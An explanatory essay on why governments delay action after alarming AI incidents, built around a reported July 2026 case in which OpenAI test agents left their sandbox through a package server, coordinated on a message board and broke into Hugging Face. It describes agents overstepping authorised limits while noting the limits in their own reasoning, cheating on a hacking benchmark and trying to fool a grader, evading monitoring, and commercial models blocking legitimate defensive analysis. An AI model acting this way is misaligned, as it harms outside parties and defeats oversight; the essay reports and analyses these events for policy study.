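# Policy paralysis after alarming AI incidents: how institutions come to wait indefinitely

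## What does it mean to wait indefinitely after an AI incident?

Policy paralysis is a government's repeated failure to decide whether to prepare for a danger, even though new events keep making the decision relevant. In AI policy, these events are incidents in which a system does something unexpected that many observers find frightening. Critics then often show that the first accounts were wrong or overstated, which gives officials a reason to wait until they know more. Waiting can be sensible, but it can also go on for years, because each new incident brings its own dispute about the facts and nobody has said which facts would be enough to decide whether to prepare.

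The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to shape, calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first mistake follows from a false alarm, which is a warning that people act on or widely believe, but whose danger proves absent or minor. The second is a missed alarm, in which nobody acts on the warning and the danger proves real.

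### The vocabulary

An alarming incident is an event in which an AI system does something that many people take as a sign of serious danger, whether or not it caused harm. The main example is from July 2026, when AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported. The OECD's public monitor calls an event an AI incident if harm has occurred and an AI hazard if harm is only plausible, so an alarming incident can be either. For example, the monitor's entry *UK Navy to Deploy AI-Powered System for Underwater Surveillance* (2025) lists a plan for submarine-hunting drones as a hazard because the drones had hurt nobody.

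OpenAI is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. It was testing agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent can book a flight, for example, whereas a chatbot can only tell you which ones are available. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying model does as a chatbot, so safety depends on the tools and surroundings as well as the model. This is why developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the system away from the outside world, such as a computer with no network connection. Casper, a researcher whom Scientific American interviewed about the July test, thought it was "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well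 monitored".

A warning shot is an incident that does limited damage and that people take as evidence that worse may follow. People can disagree widely about whether an event qualifies, as they do about the July break-in. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, considers it the clearest warning shot so far. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun, in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, sees it mainly as a publicity campaign by a company that wants its technology to look powerful. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely in 2023, the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", a remark that a reader quotes under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. One person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

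A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Office workers who have been politely ignoring a smell of smoke get up and leave when the bell rings. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that there will be no such signal for AI. As Grace (2021) puts it, he meant that no future development will make it respectable instead of embarrassing to express alarm openly.

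Preparation covers measures that a government or company takes before anyone has proven the danger, such as reporting duties, inspection capacity, emergency powers and stronger defences. For example, a government could require developers to tell a regulator about every escape from a sandbox. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues for such reporting on the ground that it builds the capacity to respond. Preparation is different from restricting or halting AI development, since a government could impose this reporting rule without changing the pace of research.

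### How the waiting repeats

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes a "recursive debate" in which frightening reports appear and "debunkings" soon follow. The cycle has six steps when the official response is included.

1. Someone reports an incident. It may be the developer, the victim or an outside researcher, and the first report may attract little notice. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on July 16, and in Hindustan Times' telling hardly anyone cared until OpenAI claimed responsibility five days later.
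2. Alarm follows. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, collected the early coverage, which included The Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and a reference to *The Terminator* from the Associated Press.
3. Critics correct the report. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued three months after the event that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that commentators had swallowed the industry's own account of their power.
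4. Officials, who now have two incompatible accounts in front of them, ask for better evidence before they commit to anything.
5. Attention moves on. Surveys find plenty of worry about AI when pollsters ask about it directly, but only about half a percent of Gallup's respondents name it, or technology generally, as the country's most important problem, a gap that *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* stresses.
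6. The next incident arrives, and everyone judges it afresh.

Corrections can also be slow when the true cause is more alarming than the one first reported. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical case in which early news reports blame hospital deaths on a power cut or a bad firmware update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has stopped following the story.

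The sixth step turns the sequence into a cycle. *Profitable Panic*, a newsletter article from the autumn of 2026, reviews a batch of incidents, including a false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to a police website, where a spam filter caught it, and unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents on Wikimedia's sites, which altered nothing that readers could see. "Examined individually, each incident deflated", the article concludes. That may be true of every incident, but it doesn't settle what they show together. The article also objects to simply adding incidents up, because nobody reports the far larger number of AI systems that run without trouble. The objection is fair, but answering it would require someone to count both the incidents and the trouble-free systems, and judging each case afresh doesn't produce those counts.

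None of the steps requires bad faith. The fourth needs the most careful checking, since officials may have held back for reasons other than a lack of evidence, or may not have held back at all, and either is easy to overlook.

### Waiting with a stopping rule, and without one

A stopping rule is a condition or date, set in advance, that ends the waiting. A doctor who sends a child with earache home without antibiotics usually gives the parents one by telling them to come back for a prescription if the pain has not gone by Thursday or the fever passes 39 degrees. A homeowner who notices a damp patch on the ceiling might decide to call a roofer if it gets worse, but never mark its edge. After each storm he compares the patch with his memory of it from the last one, finds it about the same, and leaves it. He has no stopping rule, so he could keep waiting even as the patch slowly grows.

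The doctor, unlike the homeowner, said what evidence would count, by when, and what would follow. If nobody has said what evidence would count, people can honestly dismiss any new finding after they have seen it, because real incidents are always untidy. In the July test, for example, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products, so the event was bound to be a poor guide to how those products behave. If there is no date, a quiet year becomes a reason to wait another year, even when nobody was looking for trouble. And if nobody has said what would follow, the evidence may only start a new argument about what to do.

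That last gap causes delay because of lead time, the interval between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. Suppose a government needs eighteen months to hire and train inspectors, and conclusive proof of some danger would appear six months before the harm. A government that waits for that proof will have its inspectors ready a year after the harm. To have them ready in time, it has to act on an earlier, weaker signal or on a fixed date, and accept that it will sometimes hire inspectors who turn out not to be needed.

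One way to build in such a stop is to set a trigger, an observable event that a body has said in advance will lead to a specific action. The promise to act is an if-then commitment. For example, a regulator might promise to inspect a developer's sandbox within a month if an agent under test reaches another company's servers. A participant in the online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggested a looser version, in which the parties agree in advance that a certain event should count as the tipping point for action.

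Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026) is a very clear example of waiting without a stopping rule. It endorses the advice of Mani Basharzad, of the Institute of Economic Affairs, that "we should do nothing about AI", and recommends that policymakers "sit back, observe, study, and watch the data pile up" so that they can later take a targeted approach to real problems. The article is mostly about jobs and the economy, where its advice has some support because forecasts of mass displacement have not come true so far. But it does not say how much data would be enough, or what anyone should do once they have it. Yudkowsky tests positions like this by asking for a schedule of what should start and how long before the danger arrives, and in his view someone without one is just procrastinating.

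People who take the danger very seriously sometimes wait in the same way. They expect a bad enough warning shot to eventually force governments to act, but do not say how bad it would have to be.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments over an incident tend to mix up three questions: whether the first reports were accurate, whether the danger is serious, and whether to prepare. Investigators can answer the first from logs and server records. The second depends on what AI systems in general can do and how fast that is changing, and a single incident provides little evidence of either. The third also depends on what the preparations would cost, how long they would take, and how bad it would be to go without them.

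The answers to these questions can differ. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a popular account of the July break-in in which successive "civilizations" of agents rose, felt excitement and died. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a reply by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who rejected this description on the grounds that the agents are software and feel nothing. Seth's answer to the first question, at least for Patel's version, is therefore no. Yet in the same post he wrote that the agents' behaviour underlined "the need to massively improve evaluation/sandboxing". He objected to the talk of civilizations partly because it drew attention away from the lax sandboxing that had let the hack happen, so he treated the correction as a reason to prepare.

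Others share his view. The Korea Times' editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) blames the recent incidents on flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix, and finds no expert consensus behind predictions of extinction. It still asks the US Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, settle who is liable for harm to outsiders, and pay for testing of high-risk models. The big-tent essay calls warnings of human extinction sincere but wrong, yet considers it reasonable to believe that policymakers are "drastically underinvesting in protecting society against AI risks". Breakthrough Journal finds little evidence that the agents in July acted of their own volition, but argues that governments should still account for what criminals and hostile states could do with such tools.

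These writers can hold both views because deciding to prepare often requires less certainty than deciding what happened. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, argues that in a military crisis a warning may justify contingency planning or more intelligence collection before anyone is confident of what it means. It also cautions that precautions carry risks, because a deployment that one side considers prudent can look to the other like preparation for an attack. Cheap and reversible measures are easier to justify than drastic ones.

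The questions are not wholly independent, though. If it turned out that OpenAI had deliberately given its agents access to Hugging Face, the case for stricter sandbox rules would lose its best example. Honest supporters of such rules would have to admit that, though they could still argue from other evidence. A suspicion that companies exaggerate for publicity, however, is not enough to dismiss their findings. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face*, an expert commenting on such demonstrations acknowledged the marketing but added, "That doesn't make the findings untrue."

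### Whether "paralysis" is the right word

Governments dispute the accusation that they are paralysed. McConnell and 't Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, define policy inaction as an instance or pattern of non-intervention on an issue where other plausible interventions did not take place. The plausibility condition matters because every government leaves almost everything undone. McConnell and 't Hart note that a government criticised for doing nothing may reply that it is doing everything it realistically can. They also count a deliberate decision to wait for more evidence as a form of inaction, and sometimes the better choice. Their use of "policy paralysis" is narrower than the definition above, covering only stalemates within decision-making bodies or among partners who need to act together. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a ministry has judged it wise to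 wait or cannot make up its mind.

Institutions were also visibly active after the July break-in. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter article, lists events from one week in September 2026, when California's governor signed two AI bills, senators were drafting a duty of care for frontier developers, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. The article traces all of this to the break-in. Its complaint is close to the opposite of paralysis, since it objects that the companies responsible were writing the response and that the proposed rules would do nothing about sandboxes.

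To call a government paralyzed, one has to show that it had a workable measure available, that the question came up more than once, and that the government neither adopted nor rejected the measure. A parliament that debates a reporting duty and votes against it has made a decision, even if a bad one. A bill that senators draft after every incident but never bring to a vote is better evidence of paralysis.

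## What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, and what do the critics dispute?

Most of the public record of the July break-in comes from three documents. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew who had attacked it. OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, published a technical report on August 26. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them access for six days.

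### The test and the early signs

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, the agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a bit of hidden data that proves the attack worked. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its commercial products from helping with dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the coding product's standing instructions to stay within set limits, and without the second model that reviews its risky commands. Their sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through an internal package server, which stored ready-made software for them to install.

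Agents had been misusing the server since the spring. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that required online files it couldn't open, and the agent tried and failed to break through the server to reach them. Four days later, another agent was missing a different file and left a note on the server asking any other agent to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some had reached the internet through the server, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden access.

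In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents continued until the volume of their activity knocked out the server on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt it, closed the routes the agents had used, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The managers responsible for incident response had not realised how much the agents were communicating with one another. Axios says in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", and OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

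### The break-in

Within a day of the restart, agents were back on the public internet through a weakness OpenAI had not known about. On the evening of July 8, one agent that was stuck on an exercise began posting messages on the server where agents in other sandboxes could read them. A few hours later, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched eventually joined, and by July 13 they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some agents handed out assignments that others carried out.

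The agents spent most of their effort on cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise, but they didn't think the flags alone would be enough. The published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a grader that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their attempts to learn how to fool this grader. OpenAI had not set one up, and as Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have earned a perfect score by simply submitting the flags.

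On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next day agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers leak secrets, and later that day they ran commands on the servers. About 700 agents took part. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not discover why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

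OpenAI did not notice the attack as it happened. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, after reading the public disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. During the cleanup, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stashed online. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested the companies were investigating the same attack. By then it was July 20, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

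### What the agents' records contain

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The article cited a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent had been mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously, and "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts, which the outside investigators only began to read that week, contradict this account. OpenAI's models write out reasoning as they work, and there the agents often stated that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged the same limit but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

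A few agents held back. One described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

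The investigation also found that the agents' stated reasons for breaking in had more to do with the grader than with stealing an answer key, the motive given in the popular summary. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The software found that 97 mentioned getting at the grader or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main reason for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for answers.

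These findings are provisional. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. (A research model that OpenAI never meant to release powered the rest.) GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The finding that agents recognised the attack as out of scope rests on samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also limited the review to a narrow set of dates. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

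Other organisations found similar cases once they looked. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent had tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. The two rates are not comparable, because Anthropic counted intrusions across many runs and the institute counted every unsanctioned action in one hacking test. But the cases make it harder to treat the July incident as a problem specific to OpenAI.

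Some critics dispute what caused the event, and others dispute how serious it was or how likely it is to happen again. The policy that would follow depends on which of these points the critics are right about.

### "It was marketing"

Others online shared John Thickstun's suspicion that the affair was mainly publicity, and put it more bluntly. One Bluesky user told Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, that it was "basically a marketing pitch for their models". In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this ridiculous. OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked one of its partners, and the company took days to notice. The order of events supports him. Hugging Face published first, without knowing that OpenAI was involved, and had already reported the attack to law enforcement. If the attack had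 been a stunt, Hugging Face would have had to go along with it even when reporting it as a crime.

Newton acknowledges a better version of the argument, which is that even if OpenAI did not plan the break-in, it could still benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of how capable its models are. OpenAI's report gives some grounds for this suspicion. In it, the company calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents going on the offensive without authorisation, and advises other organisations to adopt more AI for defence, advice that could bring it customers.

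Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that a company is unlikely to invent an incident that made it pause training, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said this one did. Alexander admits that he is taking Altman's word for the pause, and promises to "eat crow" if it turns out that OpenAI needed to rearrange its hardware anyway. His reply is weaker than Newton's because it depends on OpenAI's own account, whereas Newton can rely on the victim's independent report.

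If the marketing charge is right, readers should discount OpenAI's claims about how formidable its agents were, but the break-in still happened. The natural remedy is to get the facts from someone outside the company, as METR has proposed. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to establish which models an incident involved and which safeguards were active, and then to trace the behaviour back to its origins in training. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

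### Human and engineering failure

The Week's *Rogue AI* quotes Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai of TechCrunch, who attributes the breach to a "very human mistake". Higgins also blamed OpenAI's failure to restrict its agents. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have "air gapped" the test, meaning physically separated the machines from the outside world, though he said he did not know the details of the setup. On this view, the agents behaved roughly as one would expect of hacking software with its filters off, and the newsworthy part is that a rich company ran them on a network from which they could reach the outside world.

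The record supports much of this. Townhall repeats a harsher claim from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that OpenAI's engineers saw the exploit and let it run, which is about half right. OpenAI's staff did see agents misusing the package server on June 27, and they let the test continue. But that was two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI closed the weakness the agents had been using, and they escaped in July through a different one. OpenAI's report contains no sign that anyone watched the July attack happen.

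It is harder to say whether competent engineering would have been enough. OpenAI found and fixed a hole in early July, but agents were back on the internet within a day of restarting. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, calls it an open secret among developers that they had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". OpenAI, however, says that the monitoring system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that agents attack outside infrastructure over 100 times less often when they run with the instructions that its products use. If those figures are accurate, fairly ordinary precautions would greatly reduce the risk. But they come from OpenAI's own tests after the event, and Wijk and colleagues did not check them.

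Newton answers that developers are responsible for what their models do but do not fully control them. I think most of the engineering critics could accept this without conceding much.

The critics dispute what caused the incident. The cause also affects how likely a similar incident is, because a company can fix a careless setup more easily than an unsolved scientific problem.

If they are right, the case for rules gets stronger. A government that blames negligence can set containment standards, require a developer to stop a test when agents leave the sandbox, and make it pay for damage to outsiders. But Beth Barnes of METR, whom Alexander quotes, credits OpenAI for testing models with their refusals turned down, because the public needs to know what the models can do and a company could easily avoid the trouble by not testing. Penalties that fall only on companies that test might lead to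 less testing.

### The word "rogue"

Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI, and the linguist Emily Bender object that talk of "rogue" agents treats software as if it were a person. Their objection is also about blame, since a story in which the machine rebelled makes the people who built it, set its task and left it running look like bystanders. Common Dreams quotes a critic who says the term stops people from telling autonomy apart from a faulty reward function, the rule used to score a model's success during training. When Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute discussed the case on PBS, the presenter said she considers the "gone rogue" headlines the wrong story.

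The METR investigation provides some support for these critics. It describes many named agents that recruit volunteers, honour commitments and sacrifice their own chances for the group. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI tools that selected these anecdotes may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

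Another Bluesky user made a stronger claim to Newton, that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". This does not fit the facts. The prompt told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, so they were not following instructions when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report points to training, where models had earned rewards for reaching answers by unintended routes. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied the original instead and got full marks. This kind of cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more common as training went on. The Common Dreams critic's description of a faulty reward function therefore fits part of the problem.

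The agents produced text saying that an action was unauthorised and then carried it out, and this finding holds without any claim about their psychology. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) uses "rogue" in about this sense, for agents that got into another company's networks without any human knowing or approving. Readers who dislike the word can substitute "unauthorised" without changing anything that matters for policy.

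The dispute over language is about what caused the event, especially who is responsible. It does not make the event less serious or less likely to recur. Dignum herself calls for duties to test systems and for liability when they do harm.

### Behaviour that anyone could have predicted

Some observers mainly blame the exam. David Spies, another writer in Alexander's collection, argues that ExploitGym's designers knew their exercises had unintended solutions and relied on an AI judge to reject those solutions afterwards instead of removing them. Alexander's summary of this argument goes too far in saying that the agents had to guess which solution the designers wanted, because their instructions named the flaw to exploit. But the exam did have a serious defect. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs may be impossible to break in the intended way. In OpenAI's tests,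 198 of the 898 exercises were never solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained its agents to keep trying and gave them days to work, so they were likely to look for a dishonest solution when a problem had no honest one.

Buck Shlegeris, a prominent AI safety researcher, suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, meaning training to behave as their developers intend. If so, he warned, the incident is weak evidence about whether such training works, and people who worry about AI could "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Alexander calls this warning useful but points out that Shlegeris was only guessing about the training. The later reports did not settle the question, because OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained the research model. They did establish that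 GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model with ordinary training, also took part, though without its filters.

People who think the behaviour was predictable disagree about whether its predictability is comforting. Altman said the hack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Alexander is baffled by the surprise and thinks anyone who had read the literature on AI risk should have seen it coming. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* takes the same view in its title, and matches the agents' conduct to indicators of lost control, such as acquiring resources they had no authority to use.

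This critique suggests that more incidents are likely, because faulty tests and rewards for cheating are common in the industry, and OpenAI says that every leading model shows some form of the problem. If it is correct, a regulator has little reason to wait for another incident like the one at Hugging Face before asking developers to check their tests for impossible tasks and report cheating found during training. The regulator would also have less reason to treat the agents' conduct as evidence of a new and mysterious drive.

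### How much harm the agents did

The economist Tyler Cowen emphasised how little damage the agents had caused, and Alexander took him to mean that the episode should make people worry less. Much of the evidence supports Cowen's point. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. The agents took some private data and code, including benchmark files, and modified one private code repository, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still shut them down. The damage was mild compared with that of criminal hacking, in which attackers may lock up a hospital's records for ransom.

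Alexander compares the reasoning to that of a town that has a hurricane forecast, gets light rain from the first cloud, and concludes that the storm will not be so bad. The first example of a danger can be mild because the danger is still growing, or because there will be many more chances for harm. His comparison works because everyone knows what a hurricane does after the first rain. For AI, where we lack that knowledge, he relies on two facts, that hacking can do great damage and that AI systems keep improving. Those facts show that a worse attack is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how often agents in a test will accidentally carry one out, and Cowen can reasonably ask for more than an analogy on that question.

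The details of the attack make the low damage less reassuring. One agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It wrote that it should hold off because of "huge ethical risks", but it kept using its stolen credentials for other purposes. The attack lost most of its force when hundreds of agents stopped for an unknown reason, before Hugging Face had shut any of them out. Hobbhahn, another of Scientific American's interviewees, thinks OpenAI was lucky that the breach hit an AI company instead of ordinary people. Hugging Face had AI tools that spotted the intrusion and staff who could rebuild the affected machines, which a small hospital or town council might not have.

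This critique concerns only the incident's severity. If it is right, the incident supports modest measures, such as reporting duties and ordinary security rules for test environments, but provides little support for emergency powers. Even a harmless escape can reveal a weak sandbox, and reporting it is a small burden.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Another suspicion is that large developers welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors cannot. The newsletter *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* complained that the companies responsible were writing the response. The open letter "Pacing The Frontier" attracted the same distrust. In it, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Alexander welcomed the letter but thought there was about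 a 30 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind it.

The argument is strongest on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Newton's newsletter reports that OpenAI has lobbied in Washington for restrictions on Chinese open models, although it also signed a public letter supporting open models. Anthropic has also lobbied for restrictions, but denies that it wants to ban open models as a category. However, the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed and ran on OpenAI's own computers, so a rule against open models would not have stopped them.

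The companies on the other side have interests too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open model instead. Within days of OpenAI's admission, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open tools for cyber defence, which Platformer regards as mostly a lobbying effort. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for $100 million to help build defences and shared posts crediting the Chinese model with a "heroic stand". Alexander points out that the model only helped to read the logs after the attackers had got everything they wanted.

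This affects what a good rule would look like, though it is not evidence of what caused the break-in, how severe it was or how likely another is. A requirement that applies to anyone who tests dangerous hacking abilities in a sandbox would fall first on OpenAI and its largest competitors, while a licence that every developer needs before releasing a model could protect them. Officials who suspect the industry's motives can choose the first kind of rule and write it without the companies' help.

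Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that AI systems are as capable as their makers claim, published Anil Seth's rebuttal of the story about "civilizations" of agents. Marcus is about as sceptical of the industry's account of itself as any of these critics, and he calls the US government paralysed.

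## How can fair criticism of single incidents add up to repeated inaction?

A government can wait too long to act even if every criticism it hears is accurate. Each criticism reduces the alarm about one incident, and officials who return to their original view each time never learn what the incidents show as a whole. Research on emergencies and engineering accidents shows how this can happen to people who are neither careless nor dishonest.

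### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky built his 2017 essay on fire alarms around a social psychology experiment described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latane and Darley, 1968). The experimenters asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a small room, then piped in white smoke through a wall vent. Some students sat alone, some sat in groups of three, and others sat with two actors told to act as if nothing were wrong. The experimenters watched through one-way glass and stopped after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

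Eighteen of the 24 students who sat alone reported the smoke, but only one of the ten who sat with the actors did. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups of three ordinary students. If each of these students had been as likely to report it as those who sat alone, someone would have done so in about 98 percent of groups. Students who didn't report the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suspected a "truth gas".

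Yudkowsky explains the result by embarrassment. Nobody wants to look panicky, so people hide their worry while glancing at others who are hiding theirs. Katja Grace points out that Latane and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people see calm faces around them and conclude that there is no danger. The difference matters for officials because those who are embarrassed are already worried and would act if something made it respectable, while those reassured by calm colleagues need more evidence. Officials who see no other ministry acting could be in either position.

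Yudkowsky argues that people will be able to dispute every warning sign from AI until the end. Even insiders can miss what is coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky's more useful argument is that people are bad at judging how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive things a machine does will tend to be those that have an easy shortcut. Some people once expected that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it relied largely on searching enormous numbers of moves, so observers learned more about chess than about how near such intelligence was.

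The same argument applies to alarming behaviour. The first AI system to lie to its developers or escape a sandbox will probably do so in an unimpressive way, and critics will be right to point that out. Critics may therefore have a fair objection to every early incident, whether or not a serious danger is growing.

### Whether people need an alarm

Grace accepts that fear of looking foolish makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was ringing too. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and quickly obeyed a person in a vest. When a Woolworths store burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace is unsure how much of that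 was due to social pressure.

She also argues that groups often become cautious without any single decisive signal. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. She thinks concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists splice together from different organisms) grew in roughly this way, spreading from a few worried researchers. In her view, embarrassment slows a group down but doesn't stop it from acting. She adds that someone who had good reasons to do nothing about AI shouldn't start acting merely because no alarm will ever sound.

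Grace's history is brief, and she chose cases in which caution did build up, so it cannot show how often caution fails to build. Still, it is a good answer to the idea that people will sit in a smoky room forever. It also suggests that the fault may lie in whether concerns accumulate. Her group gets more worried because each remark about the smoke adds to the ones before it. If the third person instead found some burnt toast, everyone relaxed, and the next smell of smoke started the conversation again from nothing, the group could keep checking for a long time without acting.

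Grace's last objection is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decided how much smoke should set one off, and schools taught children to leave when they heard it. She therefore expects common knowledge about AI to come more readily from a social change, such as a famous scientist declaring it a problem, than from a technical milestone.

The open letter that AI company employees published in the summer of 2026 was a small alarm that people created themselves. Its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander admits that the letter's request was unspecific, but he values the letter because it showed everyone inside the companies that their executives would accept support for a slowdown. However, it mainly reached people in the industry and did not commit any government to act.

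### How the standard moves

Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire at an approaching car and kill the driver, nobody calls it a warning shot. The term applies only when nothing terrible happened, so an innocent explanation is always available. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot has therefore committed to nothing, because they can decide whether any incident counts as one.

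Gwern adds that an early attempt at deception by a weak system will look inept, or even sweet, as when a small child threatens to kill you. Adults laugh because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but AI has no such record. Worried people can also reason in a circle, since someone who already expects disaster can call almost any malfunction a warning shot. It is more informative to check whether people's reasons for dismissing past incidents have held up.

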